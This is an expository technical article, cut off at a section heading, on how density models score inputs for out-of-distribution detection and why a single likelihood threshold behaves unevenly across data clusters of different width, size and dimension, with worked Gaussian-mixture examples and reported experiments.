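# Uniformity of learned density models and out-of-distribution detection on clustered data

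## What is a density model, and how does it flag unfamiliar inputs?

A density model is a statistical model that learns from examples to assign a probability density to every possible input. The density is high where the examples lie close together and low where they are sparse. Engineers use density models to generate new images and sounds, and also to flag unfamiliar inputs. An input with very low density is unlike the examples, and a system that receives one may do better to stop and hand the case to a person. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a distribution other than the one that produced the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. OOD detection is the task of telling the two apart.

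The usual detector flags an input when its density falls below a single threshold. This is a problem when the data form clusters, because one cluster can be thousands of times denser than another without being any more familiar. To judge whether density measures familiarity well in such cases, and whether a flatter density would measure it better, we first need to know what a density is and what the best possible detector would look like.

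Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, counted inputs unlike the training data among the important sources of error in neural networks in routine use, and tried out a numerical measure of novelty on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Elflein (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, describes the same problem in modern classifiers. When a network that can only choose among a fixed set of classes, none of them birds, receives a picture of a bird, it still gives one of those classes a high probability. A density model provides a check on the input that doesn't depend on the classifier's answer.

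### Density and log-density

A density is a probability per unit of volume. Adding up the density over a region's volume gives the probability of that region. The total over all inputs must equal 1, but the density at a single point can exceed 1. For example, if a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1, its density there is 10, because 10 times the width of 0.1 is 1.

The density also depends on the units. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and halving the scale of every number multiplies the density by 2 to the power 3,072. Figures of that size overflow ordinary computer arithmetic, which is one reason researchers work with the log-density, the natural logarithm of the density, measured in nats. (Much of the literature calls it the "likelihood" or "log-likelihood".) A difference of 1 nat is a factor of about 2.7 in density, and a difference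 of 10 nats is a factor of about 22,000. Halving the scale adds about 2,129 nats to the log-density of every image, so the differences between images stay the same.

Entropy is minus the average log-density that a distribution assigns to its own samples, so more concentrated distributions have lower entropy. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 has an entropy of 1.42 nats. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 makes the distribution ten times narrower and its typical density ten times higher, which lowers the entropy by the natural logarithm of ten, 2.30, to −0.88 nats.

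### Clusters and mixtures

A cluster is a group of data points separated from other groups by a region with almost no data. The standard description of clustered data is a mixture, which adds up one density per cluster:

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + wₖpₖ(x)

Each weight w is the share of the data in its cluster, so the weights sum to 1. When the clusters are far apart, nearly all the density at a data point comes from the point's own cluster, so the log-density there is close to the log of that cluster's weight plus the log-density within the cluster.

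Theorists often make the clusters as alike as they can. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) starts from normally distributed clusters with equal weights and one shared covariance matrix, the table of numbers that sets how wide a cluster is in each direction. This simplifies the algebra, but it also gives every cluster the same width and peak density, which real clusters need not have.

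### How a model learns its density

Most density models learn by maximum likelihood: the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until the average log-density of the training examples is as high as possible. Write p for the true density of the data and q for the model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model is the average log-density lost when q replaces p:

KL(p‖q) = average of log p(x) − average of log q(x), both over x from the data

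The first average is minus the entropy of the data, which doesn't depend on the model, so raising the second average lowers the divergence by the same amount, as Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*. The divergence is zero only when the two densities agree. If the data follow a normal distribution and the model is a normal distribution with the same mean and twice the standard deviation, the divergence is 0.32 nats per example. Because the divergence is an average over all the data, it doesn't show whether the loss is large on one cluster and small on another.

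Four families of model dominate the literature, and they differ in how they arrive at q(x).

A normalizing flow maps data to simple noise by an invertible function f. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density exactly:

log q(x) = log b(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

Here b is the density of the noise and J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x. The absolute value of J's determinant measures how much f stretches a small volume around x. Probability is conserved, so if f expands a tiny neighbourhood of x to ten times its volume, the density at x is ten times the noise density at f(x). Some newer flows move the data continuously through time, and an integral replaces the determinant. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) uses such a flow on recordings of brain activity and flags those with low log-density.

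An autoregressive model splits an input into parts, such as pixels, and predicts each part from the ones before it. By the chain rule of probability, the density of the whole input is the product of the parts' conditional densities, so the log-density is the sum of their logs. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) shows photographs next to maps of how much each pixel contributed to this sum.

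A variational autoencoder models each input x as generated from a short hidden code z. The density of x is then an average over all possible codes, which takes too much computation to evaluate. Instead, an encoder network estimates which codes are likely given x, and this yields a lower bound on the log-density. The bound is the average log-density of x given codes drawn from the encoder's distribution, minus the KL divergence from that distribution to the prior over codes. It is exact only if the encoder's distribution matches the true distribution of codes given x.

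A diffusion model learns to remove noise that a fixed procedure has added to the data step by step. Its training objective is also a lower bound on the log-density. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) explain in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the trained network also defines a deterministic path from each input to pure noise. They show that following this path gives the log-density itself, up to numerical error, much as in a continuous flow. The difference matters for detection because the gap between the bound and the true value can vary from one input to the next, so ranking inputs by the bound need not rank them by density.

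### Thresholds, false alarms and misses

Likelihood scoring flags an input as OOD when its log-density falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, one usually computes the log-density of in-distribution examples and picks a value that most of them exceed; *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* gives 95% as a typical share. This requires no OOD data, but the method will wrongly flag the remaining 5% of in-distribution inputs.

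The detector can err by flagging an in-distribution input (a false alarm) or by letting an OOD input through (a miss). Suppose five in-distribution inputs have log-densities of −1.0, −1.4, −2.1, −3.0 and −5.2, and four OOD inputs have log-densities of −2.5, −4.0, −6.3 and −8.8.

| Threshold | False alarms (of 5) | Misses (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| −5.5 | 0 | 2 |
| −3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −2.3 | 2 | 0 |

No threshold avoids both errors, and the right compromise depends on how much harm each one does. Bishop (1995) pointed out in *Neural Networks* that in tumour screening, calling a healthy image a tumour leads to unnecessary tests, while missing a tumour may kill the patient. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) gives an OOD example in which an automated diagnosis system confidently classifies a new disease as a known one, and the patient gets the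 wrong treatment. Misses like these are a reason to set a high threshold, but doing so can cause many false alarms. If a hospital processes 10,000 scans of which ten are OOD, a detector that catches nine of the ten at a false-alarm rate of 5% also flags about 500 ordinary scans.

Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input gets a more "familiar" score than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, the in-distribution input has the higher log-density in 17 of the 5 × 4 = 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85.

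The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC for every pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Taking the logarithm of the density, or adding 5 nats to every input's log-density, therefore leaves the AUROC unchanged. Adding 5 nats only near one cluster can change it, because OOD inputs there may then score higher than ordinary members of other clusters.

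### The best possible score

If both the in-distribution density p and the density r of the OOD inputs are known, the best detector flags inputs in order of r/p, highest first, until it reaches a fixed allowance of false alarms. If the input space is divided into tiny cells of equal volume, flagging a cell adds false alarms in proportion to p and detections in proportion to r. A cell with p = 0.01 and r = 0.05 adds five units of detection per unit of false alarm, while a cell with p = 0.001 and r = 0.001 adds only one, even though its in-distribution density is ten times lower. Any other selection with the same allowance must leave out a cell with a higher ratio than one it includes, and swapping the two, or portions of them that add equal false alarms, would detect more OOD inputs.

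By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, the optimal familiarity score is the density ratio p(x)/r(x). Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that this ratio gives the highest detection rate at every false-alarm rate, so it also has the highest possible AUROC.

A Bayesian calculation ends at the same place. If a fraction a of all incoming inputs is OOD, then

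probability that x is OOD = 1 / (1 + (1 − a)p(x) / (a r(x)))

and this rises whenever r(x)/p(x) rises. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give both derivations. The fraction a moves the threshold and leaves the ranking alone. It can move the threshold a long way: when one input in a hundred is OOD, an input ten times denser under r than under p still has only a 9% chance of being OOD.

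The ratio is the best answer to a narrow question. It contains nothing about the classifier or other system that the alarm protects, so an input can be plainly OOD and harmless, or in-distribution and badly handled. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on a set of small photographs with about fifty human labels each. They ranked them once by OOD detection and once by how well the methods found the classifier's avoidable errors. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 for OOD images similar to the training data and 0.04 for dissimilar ones. (None of this counts against detecting OOD inputs, but a good AUROC is no proof that the deployed system makes fewer mistakes.)

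### When the density alone is enough

Because r is normally unknown, some detectors replace it in the ratio with a substitute. The simplest substitute goes back to Bishop's 1994 paper, which assumes that OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the region of possible inputs. Then r(x) is constant, dividing by it does not change the order of the inputs, and p(x) alone is an optimal score. Järve and colleagues extended Bishop's result from the single best decision to the whole ROC curve, and so to the AUROC. Likelihood scoring is thus optimal provided that the model's density ranks inputs as the true density does and that the OOD inputs are uniform, or at least distributed so that p/r still rises with p.

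In this argument, "uniform" describes how the OOD inputs are spread. The uniformity of a density model is a separate property, defined as how little the model's log-density varies over a stated region or dataset. The derivation doesn't require a flat model, and if the data density has high peaks and deep valleys, the best detector of uniformly spread OOD inputs can be a model with the same peaks and valleys.

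For clustered data, a popular shortcut is to rank inputs by their distance to the nearest cluster centre, scaled by the covariance, instead of by p. The two rankings agree only approximately, although *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) concludes that they are identical, assuming normal clusters with a shared covariance matrix and uniform OOD inputs. Halfway between two equal clusters, both contribute equally to the density, so it is twice what the nearest cluster alone would give. Unequal weights matter more. At the same distance from the centre, a cluster with 99% of the data has a log-density 4.6 nats above that of an equally wide cluster with 1%.

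Bitterwolf and colleagues question the assumption that OOD inputs are uniform. They show that scoring by density is equivalent to training an ideal classifier to tell the data from uniform noise. For images, uniform noise is television static, and they doubt that a classifier trained against static would have much useful information about photographs of unfamiliar objects. *FLatS* (Lin and Gu, 2023) gives a simple example in which likelihood scoring fails. Let the in-distribution data be normal around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the OOD data normal around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Likelihood scoring treats the point 0 as more familiar than the point 1 because its in-distribution density is higher. Yet the density ratio r/p is 10 at 0 and about 3 × 10⁻²¹ at 1. Likelihood scoring has an AUROC of about 0.06 on this data, while the density ratio reaches 0.94. The density in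 this example is exactly correct, and Zhang and Wischik use the same construction to argue that high density on OOD inputs is consistent with ordinary probability. In their view, low density is a sound test for outliers, meaning rare inputs, but an input from another distribution need not be rare under the first. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews reported failures on real images, which include AUROCs as low as 0.095, from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

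Re-expressing the inputs in new coordinates multiplies p and r at each point by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. The density p does change, and the ranking of points by density can change with it. Järve and colleagues give an example on a single line, where an order-preserving change of scale moves the denser of two points below the other. OOD inputs that are uniform in one set of coordinates are generally not uniform in another. Järve and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that suitable coordinates always exist. Finding them would seem to require knowing r, and the uniformity assumption is a substitute for that knowledge.

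## Why does even a correct density differ between clusters?

Density is probability per unit of volume, so if two clusters hold equal shares of the data, the one that occupies less volume has the higher density. A perfect model of the data has to reproduce this difference. With one or two measurements per input the difference is modest, but with a hundred it can be so large that practically every member of one cluster has a lower density than every member of another. The size of the difference follows from an identity that relates average log-density to entropy.

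### The entropy identity

Let m(x) be the density that a model assigns to x, and let Q be any distribution of inputs, with density q(x) and entropy H(Q). The KL divergence from Q to the model is the average of log q(x) minus the average of log m(x), both over Q. The first of these averages is −H(Q), so

average of log m(x) over Q = −KL(Q‖m) − H(Q)

For the training distribution, this identity is the familiar argument for maximum likelihood. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, applied it to data from other distributions, where H(Q) varies from one dataset to the next and can outweigh the divergence. Write P for the training distribution. Inputs from Q have the higher average log-density whenever

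KL(Q‖m) + H(Q) < KL(P‖m) + H(P)

For a perfect model, KL(P‖m) is zero, so samples from Q get a higher average log-density than samples from P whenever the entropy of Q is below that of P by more than KL(Q‖P). Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem proposed that this is why models trained on varied photographs give higher densities to simpler images, but other researchers dispute that entropy is the main cause.

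Nothing in the derivation requires Q to be out-of-distribution. It can just as well be one cluster of the training data. Suppose the model is perfect, so that m is the true mixture p, and the clusters are far apart. At a typical member of cluster k, p(x) is then very nearly wₖpₖ(x), the cluster's share times its own density. The divergence from the cluster to the whole mixture is the average of log pₖ(x) − log wₖpₖ(x), which is −ln wₖ. The identity becomes

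average log-density on cluster k = ln wₖ − Hₖ

where Hₖ is the entropy of the cluster taken alone. The first term reflects the probability that the model must give to the other clusters: a cluster with half the data has half the density it would have by itself. The second reflects how widely the cluster spreads. For two clusters, the difference between the averages is the difference between their entropies plus the log of the ratio of their shares.

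The identity assumes that Q has a density. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem doubt that this holds for images, which may occupy a lower-dimensional surface within the space of all pixel values. A distribution on such a surface has no ordinary density or entropy. Normally distributed clusters have both, so the calculation can be done exactly for them.

### Two clusters in 100 dimensions

In one example, two normally distributed clusters each contain half the data, and each input consists of 100 independent numbers. Every number has a standard deviation of 1 in the wide cluster and 0.5 in the tight cluster. The cluster centres are 50 apart.

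A normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions has an entropy of d × (1.419 + ln σ) nats. That gives 141.9 nats for the wide cluster and 72.6 for the tight one. A cluster's average log-density under a correct model is the log of its share, here ln 0.5 or −0.7, minus its entropy, which gives −142.6 for the wide cluster and −73.3 for the tight one. These differ by 100 ln 2, about 69 nats, which is a factor of roughly 10³⁰ in density.

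Each cluster's share of the data matters far less than its width. If one cluster had ten times as many members as the other, the difference in log density would change by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The wide cluster would need about 10³⁰ members for each member of the tight one to cancel the 69 nats.

These figures ignore what each cluster adds to the density near the other. With the same simplification, the entropy of the whole mixture is approximately the average of the clusters' entropies, weighted by share, minus the sum of each share times its log. In the example this comes to 107.9 nats, so the average log-density over all the data is −107.9. *Theoretical Error Analysis of Entropy Approximation for Gaussian Mixture* (Furuya, Kusumoto and colleagues, 2022) bounds the error in this approximation. The bound depends on how far apart the clusters are, measured for round clusters as the distance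 between the centres divided by the sum of the standard deviations. Here that is 50/1.5, about 33, which puts the error below 10⁻⁸³ nats. Even when two clusters overlap heavily, the error cannot exceed 1 nat.

### How log-density varies within a cluster

An average gives little information about a threshold, because a threshold applies to single inputs. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitted a mixture of normal distributions to "normal" system states and applied the threshold from training to new data, in an application to epileptic seizures. To choose such a threshold in advance, one needs to know what fraction of ordinary inputs will have a density below it. For this purpose, Szymkowiak Have (2003), in *Data mining in medical databases*, defines a function that gives, for every threshold t, the probability that an input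 from the data has a density below t.

One can estimate this function by generating a large artificial sample from the mixture, computing each point's density and ranking the results. Larsen (2003), in *Distribution of the Density of a Gaussian Mixture*, derived a formula that makes the sample unnecessary. Generating a point from a mixture amounts to picking cluster k with probability wₖ and then picking a point x from that cluster. If the clusters are far apart compared with their widths, the log-density at x is

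log p(x) = bₖ − ½D²

Here bₖ is the log-density at the cluster's centre, ln wₖ − ½ ln |2πΣₖ|, where Σₖ is the cluster's covariance matrix. D is the distance from x to the centre, with each direction measured in the cluster's own standard deviations. For x drawn from the cluster, D² is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables, so it follows the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and variance 2d.

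Over the whole dataset, the log-density thus follows a mixture of shifted chi-square distributions, reversed and halved in scale. The share of the data below a log-density t is

probability that log p(x) < t = sum over k of wₖ × probability that χ²(d) > 2(bₖ − t)

When t is above bₖ, all of cluster k lies below the threshold. The chi-square part is the same for every cluster, and only bₖ and the share differ. A cluster's width and shape affect the formula only through the determinant of its covariance.

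In the example, the cluster centres have log-densities of −92.6 and −23.3. Members' log-densities average 50 nats below their centre's, with a standard deviation of 7.1 nats. A histogram of log-density therefore has one hump around −142.6 and another around −73.3. The overall average of −107.9 is about 35 nats from either hump, and almost no inputs have a log-density near it.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give a more general way to draw conclusions about single inputs from averages. Let μ be the difference between two groups' average log-densities, and let σ² be the sum of their variances. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random input from the group with the higher average has a higher log-density than a random input from the other group with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². For the two clusters, μ is 69.3 and σ² is 100, so this probability is at least 97.9%. The bound is very loose here because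 it ignores the shape of the distributions. By the chi-square formula, fewer than one pair in 500 million has the opposite order.

Larsen compared the formula with simulated data for two clusters on a line, with centres either 2 or 6 apart. The formula is more accurate at the larger separation because fewer points lie near the midpoint. At the midpoint between two equal clusters, it leaves out half the density, an error of 0.69 nats. If both clusters have a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of each cluster's points lie beyond the midpoint when the centres are 2 apart, but only 0.13% when they are 6 apart.

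### One threshold for both clusters

Suppose a single threshold rejects 5% of all the data. Log densities in the tight cluster are so much higher than in the wide one that every rejected input comes from the wide cluster. Since the wide cluster holds half the data, the threshold must reject 10% of it. The chi-square distribution with 100 degrees of freedom exceeds 118.5 with a probability of 10%, so the threshold is −92.6 − 118.5/2, or −151.8.

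| | Wide cluster | Tight cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation in each dimension | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average log-density of members | −142.6 | −73.3 |
| Usual distance of members from the centre | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Distance at which the threshold begins to reject | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| Members rejected | 10% | practically none |

Members usually lie about 5.0 from the centre, even though the density is highest at the centre. The squared distance is a sum of 100 squared deviations that average 0.25 each, so it is close to 25. Nearly all members lie between 4 and 6 from the centre, but the threshold accepts anything up to 8.0. Fewer than one member in ten trillion lies farther out than that.

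The threshold would therefore miss faults that cause small deviations from the tight cluster. Suppose OOD inputs have the same centre as the tight cluster but a standard deviation of 0.75, so they lie about 7.5 from the centre. Their entropy is 113.1 nats and their divergence from the mixture is 22.6, so by the identity their average log-density is −135.8, which is higher than the average for genuine members of the wide cluster. The threshold misses about 84% of these inputs.

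A separate cut-off for each cluster would catch almost all of them. *Detecting Novel Processes with CANDIES* (2016) describes a novelty detector that builds such cut-offs from the same chi-square result by computing the radius that contains any chosen fraction of a cluster's members. For 95% in 100 dimensions, this radius is 11.15 standard deviations, which is a distance of 11.15 in the wide cluster and 5.58 in the tight one. Only about one in 10,000 of the OOD inputs above lies within 5.58 of the tight centre.

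The single threshold is, however, the better detector if OOD inputs are uniformly spread, as Bishop assumes, because it accepts the smallest volume of all the ways to accept 95% of the data. Compared with the two separate cut-offs, it shrinks the accepted region around the wide cluster from a radius of 11.15 to 10.89. Volume in 100 dimensions grows with the hundredth power of the radius, so this small reduction makes the region's volume about eleven times smaller. The single threshold also enlarges the region around the tight cluster, but even at a radius of 8.0 that region has less than a ten-trillionth of the wide region's volume, so uniformly spread OOD inputs would almost never land there. Whether a single threshold is a mistake therefore depends on where OOD inputs occur. The neighbourhood of the tight cluster matters in a monitoring system whose faults begin as small departures from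 normal operation.

The false alarms are uneven under either assumption, and they get worse when the wide cluster is small. If the tight cluster has ten times as many members, the wide cluster holds one eleventh of the data, and a threshold that rejects 5% of all inputs rejects 55% of the wide cluster. If the wide cluster holds less than 5% of the data, the threshold rejects all of it. A difference in share may add only 2.3 nats to the difference in log-density, but it determines what fraction of the small cluster the detector rejects. In a hospital whose rarest patient group is also the most varied, the detector could flag most of that group as unfamiliar.

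The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) still uses a rule of this kind. It fits a mixture to 1,000 spectra, each reduced to eight coefficients, and flags the 1% with the lowest log-density, using one threshold of −25.32 for every cluster. It notes that this method always flags the same share of the data. In eight dimensions, if two clusters had equally many spectra but one was twice as wide, their average log-densities would differ by 5.5 nats, and nearly all the flagged spectra would come from the wider one.

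In an experiment by Szymkowiak Have, a percentage threshold was tested on two round clusters in the plane, with nine outliers added in a regular grid. Even at 0.5%, the threshold flagged many genuine members. An alternative method added a very wide extra cluster to the mixture, with ten times the covariance of the whole dataset, and flagged the points that belonged to it, which were exactly the nine outliers. This is only one toy dataset, but the result fits the theory of the density ratio. The extra cluster serves as a guess at the density of OOD inputs, and a point counts as an outlier when this cluster explains it better than the ordinary clusters do.

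Szymkowiak Have at one point describes a 5% threshold as 5% of the highest density observed in the data, which is a different rule from rejecting the 5% of inputs with the lowest density. A threshold at 5% of the highest density is just 3 nats below the densest observed member, and in the 100-dimensional example it would reject the entire wide cluster.

### Growth with dimension

Each extra dimension adds ln 2 to the difference between the clusters. The spread within a cluster grows too, but only with the square root of the number of dimensions. The table keeps the standard deviations at 1 and 0.5, the shares equal, and the threshold at 5% of all the data.

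| Dimensions | Difference in average log-density (nats) | Standard deviation within a cluster (nats) | Wide cluster rejected | Tight cluster rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 7% | 3% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 69 | 7.1 | 10% | practically none |
| 3,072 | 2,129 | 39 | 10% | practically none |

In one dimension, the two humps overlap and both clusters have some false alarms. By ten dimensions, the wide cluster has nearly all of them. At 3,072 dimensions, the size of a small colour image, a 5% difference in standard deviation is enough to separate the clusters' average log-densities by 150 nats, almost four times the spread within a cluster.

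Real clusters rarely differ by the same factor in every direction. For normal clusters with the same principal directions, the difference in entropy is the sum, over those directions, of the log of the ratio of the two standard deviations. Directions in which the two clusters are equally wide add nothing, and a cluster that is wider than another in some directions and narrower in others may have the same entropy. Because only the ratio matters, standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.001 contribute the same ln 2 as 2 and 1, even if the variation in that direction is too small to notice.

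This matters for images, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, report estimates of how many dimensions images vary in. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects and animals, two methods give estimates of 11 and 26, although each image has 3,072 pixel values. So there is very little variation in most directions around any given image, but each of those directions still counts in full towards the entropy.

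Kim and colleagues also extend the entropy identity to show how the average log-density of P minus that of Q depends on dimension. They consider a nearly perfect model of P, whose features are independent, and assume that the entropy of P exceeds that of Q by more than KL(Q‖P). By the identity, the difference is then already negative. They prove that a lower bound on it falls in proportion to the number of dimensions, and a second theorem allows features to depend on each other within separate blocks. The difference can therefore become more negative as dimensions are added, but the bound does not prove that it does. If the entropy condition also holds in each dimension separately, every added dimension does lower the difference, because the log-density of independent features is a sum over the dimensions.

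### Tests on real images

These results concern perfect or nearly perfect models, and training adds further errors. Still, in two experiments with normalizing flows, changing dimension and entropy in real images changed the ranking.

In the first, Kim and colleagues converted images into roughly independent components and kept between 30 and 1,024 of them. They trained a flow on one collection and scored another as the OOD data. SVHN, a collection of house-number photos, is visually simpler than the others.

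| Training data | OOD data | AUROC with 1,024 components | With 256 | With 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects and animals) | SVHN | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| CelebA (faces) | SVHN | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

As the theory predicts, more dimensions made the detector worse when the OOD images were simpler than the in-distribution images and better when they were more complex. But part of this trend may be due to lost information, since 30 components contain less information of every kind than 1,024 do, and that loss alone would move an AUROC towards 0.5 from above or below.

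The second experiment raised the entropy directly. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10 or CelebA and added random noise to the SVHN images alone. Without noise the flow ranked most SVHN images as more familiar than its own kind of data. As the noise grew, the AUROC rose steadily, and it was close to 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. Kim and Yoon prove that noise of standard deviation s raises the entropy of Q in d dimensions to at least

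(d/2) ln(e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πe s²)

This is exact for a normal cluster with equal width in every direction, and it can be checked on the tight cluster. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the cluster's average log-density by 2.0 nats, 1.96 from increased entropy and 0.04 from increased divergence. Noise of 0.5 lowers it by 50 nats, 35 from entropy and 15 from divergence. Noise thus increases both terms of the identity, and divergence accounts for a larger share of the drop as the noise gets stronger. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that they cannot control the divergence term, so the reversal in their experiment does not show how much entropy contributed by itself.

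Tabular data usually has far fewer dimensions than images, and Kim and colleagues found likelihood scoring much more reliable on it. On 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features, a flow had an average AUROC of 0.86 and fell below 0.5 only once. They attribute this to the low dimension and the weaker correlation between features. False alarm rates can still differ between clusters within a dataset. Ten dimensions are enough for nearly all the false alarms to fall on the wider of two clusters, and an AUROC computed over the whole dataset does not show which cluster they fall on.

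## How does training distort the density of each cluster?

Even a perfect model gives a tight cluster a much higher log-density than a wide one. A trained model adds its own errors, which can be larger in one cluster than in another. If p is the true density, q the model's, and A and B are two clusters, then

mean log q on A − mean log q on B = (mean log p on A − mean log p on B) + G

G = mean of (log q − log p) on A − mean of (log q − log p) on B

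This holds for any model, because log q is log p plus the model's error. The literature has no settled name for G, so "overconfidence gap" is a working term. The gap is positive when the average error is higher on A. In the two-cluster example, a correct density puts the tight cluster 69.3 nats above the wide one on average. A model that puts it 75 nats above has an overconfidence gap of 5.7 nats.

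### Errors of weight and errors of shape

A model can give a cluster's region the wrong total probability, or it can spread that probability wrongly within the region. Write wₖ for cluster k's true share of the data and vₖ for the probability that the model gives to its region. Write pₖ for the true density within the cluster and qₖ for the model's density there, rescaled to add up to 1. For well-separated clusters,

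mean of (log q − log p) on cluster k = ln(vₖ/wₖ) − KL(pₖ‖qₖ)

The weight term can have either sign, but the shape term can only lower the log-density, because a KL divergence is never negative. Since vₖ cannot exceed 1, the model can overstate a cluster's average log-density by at most ln(1/wₖ), which is 0.69 nats for a cluster with half the data and 4.6 nats for one with 1%. The model can understate it by any amount. On new data, an overconfidence gap of tens of nats therefore usually means that the model fits one cluster badly, and "overconfidence" on the other is a slightly misleading name for it. The upper limit does not apply to the training examples or to data that have no true density.

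### Maximum likelihood spreads density out

Maximum likelihood minimises KL(p‖q), which penalises too little density where there are data much more heavily than spare density where there are none. Suppose a cluster holds 1% of the data and the model's log-density there is 100 nats too low. This raises the average loss over all the data by 1 nat per example. If the model instead puts 10% of its probability where there are no data, the density everywhere else falls by a tenth, which raises the average loss by only 0.11 nats. Even putting half of the probability there raises it by only 0.69 nats.

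This matters most when the model is too simple for the data. For example, if a single normal distribution is fitted to two equal clusters on a line, centred at −5 and 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the maximum-likelihood fit has the mean and variance of the whole dataset, 0 and 26. Its divergence from the data is 0.94 nats, compared with 24.3 nats for a normal distribution that matches one cluster exactly. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), is lower for the second model, at 0.69 nats compared with 3.7 for the first. The maximum-likelihood fit is smoother than the true density, about four times too low at the cluster centres and about 50,000 times too high halfway between them.

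Some theory suggests that this is more general. Awasthi, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Optimization over Generative Priors via Coarse Learnability*, study a property called coarse learnability. A model fitted to m samples has this property if its density is at least the target's divided by a polynomial in m, except on an exponentially small set. They prove that maximum likelihood has the property in several simple settings, including one where a model with a single peak learns a target with several. The guarantee rules out ignoring a large cluster, but it constrains log-densities only weakly. With 10,000 samples, a factor of m² allows a shortfall of about 18 nats, and the definition doesn't require the shortfall to be equal across clusters.

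Smoothing usually costs the tighter cluster more. Awasthi and colleagues also prove coverage for over-smoothed kernel density estimators, which place a small bump of fixed width on every training example and average the bumps. With enough examples, the effect is to blur every cluster by the width of the bump. If the bumps are normal with standard deviation h, a normal cluster with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions loses

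(d/2) × [ln(1 + r) − r/(1 + r)] nats, where r = h²/σ²

In the two-cluster example, bumps with h = 0.5 lower the average log-density of the wide cluster by 1.2 nats and that of the tight cluster by 9.7. The overconfidence gap of the tight cluster over the wide one is therefore −8.5 nats, and the difference between their average log-densities shrinks from 69.3 to 60.8. The model is flatter than the data, but most of the true difference remains.

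### Small clusters and overfitting

Too much flexibility causes a different error, and it is worst in clusters with few examples. Suppose that a model uses k parameters to describe a cluster with n training examples. Near its maximum, the average log-density is roughly a quadratic function of the parameters. In suitable units, each fitted parameter misses its true value by a random amount whose square averages 1/n. The quadratic turns each miss into a gain of about 1/(2n) on the training examples, because the fit has adapted to their accidents, and a loss of about 1/(2n) on new data. Adding up over the parameters gives

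average training log-density − average held-out log-density ≈ k/n

Akaike's information criterion, a standard tool for comparing models, uses the same correction. For normal distributions, the exact correction is k/(n − d − 2), where k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of training points and d is the number of dimensions. A normal cluster in 100 dimensions has 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances, so k is 5,150.

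| Members of the cluster | Approximate excess, k/n (nats) | Exact excess (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 200 | 26 | 53 |

For a cluster with 200 members, the fitted log density is on average about 16 nats too high on the training examples and 37 nats too low on new members, so the sign of the overconfidence gap depends on the choice of data. Compared with a cluster of 10,000, the small cluster looks too dense on its training examples and too sparse on new members.

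A separate cut-off for each cluster doesn't solve this if it is set from the training data. A cut-off that 95% of the 200 training members pass would reject more than 99% of new members. A simpler model with one width per dimension and no correlations has only 200 parameters, and its training excess for the same cluster is about 1 nat. But if the real cluster has strong correlations, leaving them out makes the simpler model's density less accurate.

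The formula does not carry over to large neural networks, which share parameters between clusters and may have more parameters than examples. One can still compare their training and held-out log-densities cluster by cluster. Regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fit simple, can also reverse the direction of the error. *Learning Deep Kernels for Exponential Family Densities* (Wenliang, Sutherland and colleagues, 2019) analyses a model that builds its log-density from smooth kernel functions. When two clusters are completely separate, the model fits each one as if it were alone, but with a stronger penalty on the smaller cluster, because the fitting term averages over all the data and the penalty does not. A cluster with a tenth of the data contributes a tenth of the fitting term, which is equivalent to fitting it alone with ten times the penalty. This tends to make the small cluster's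 density too smooth.

### Score matching and the weights of clusters

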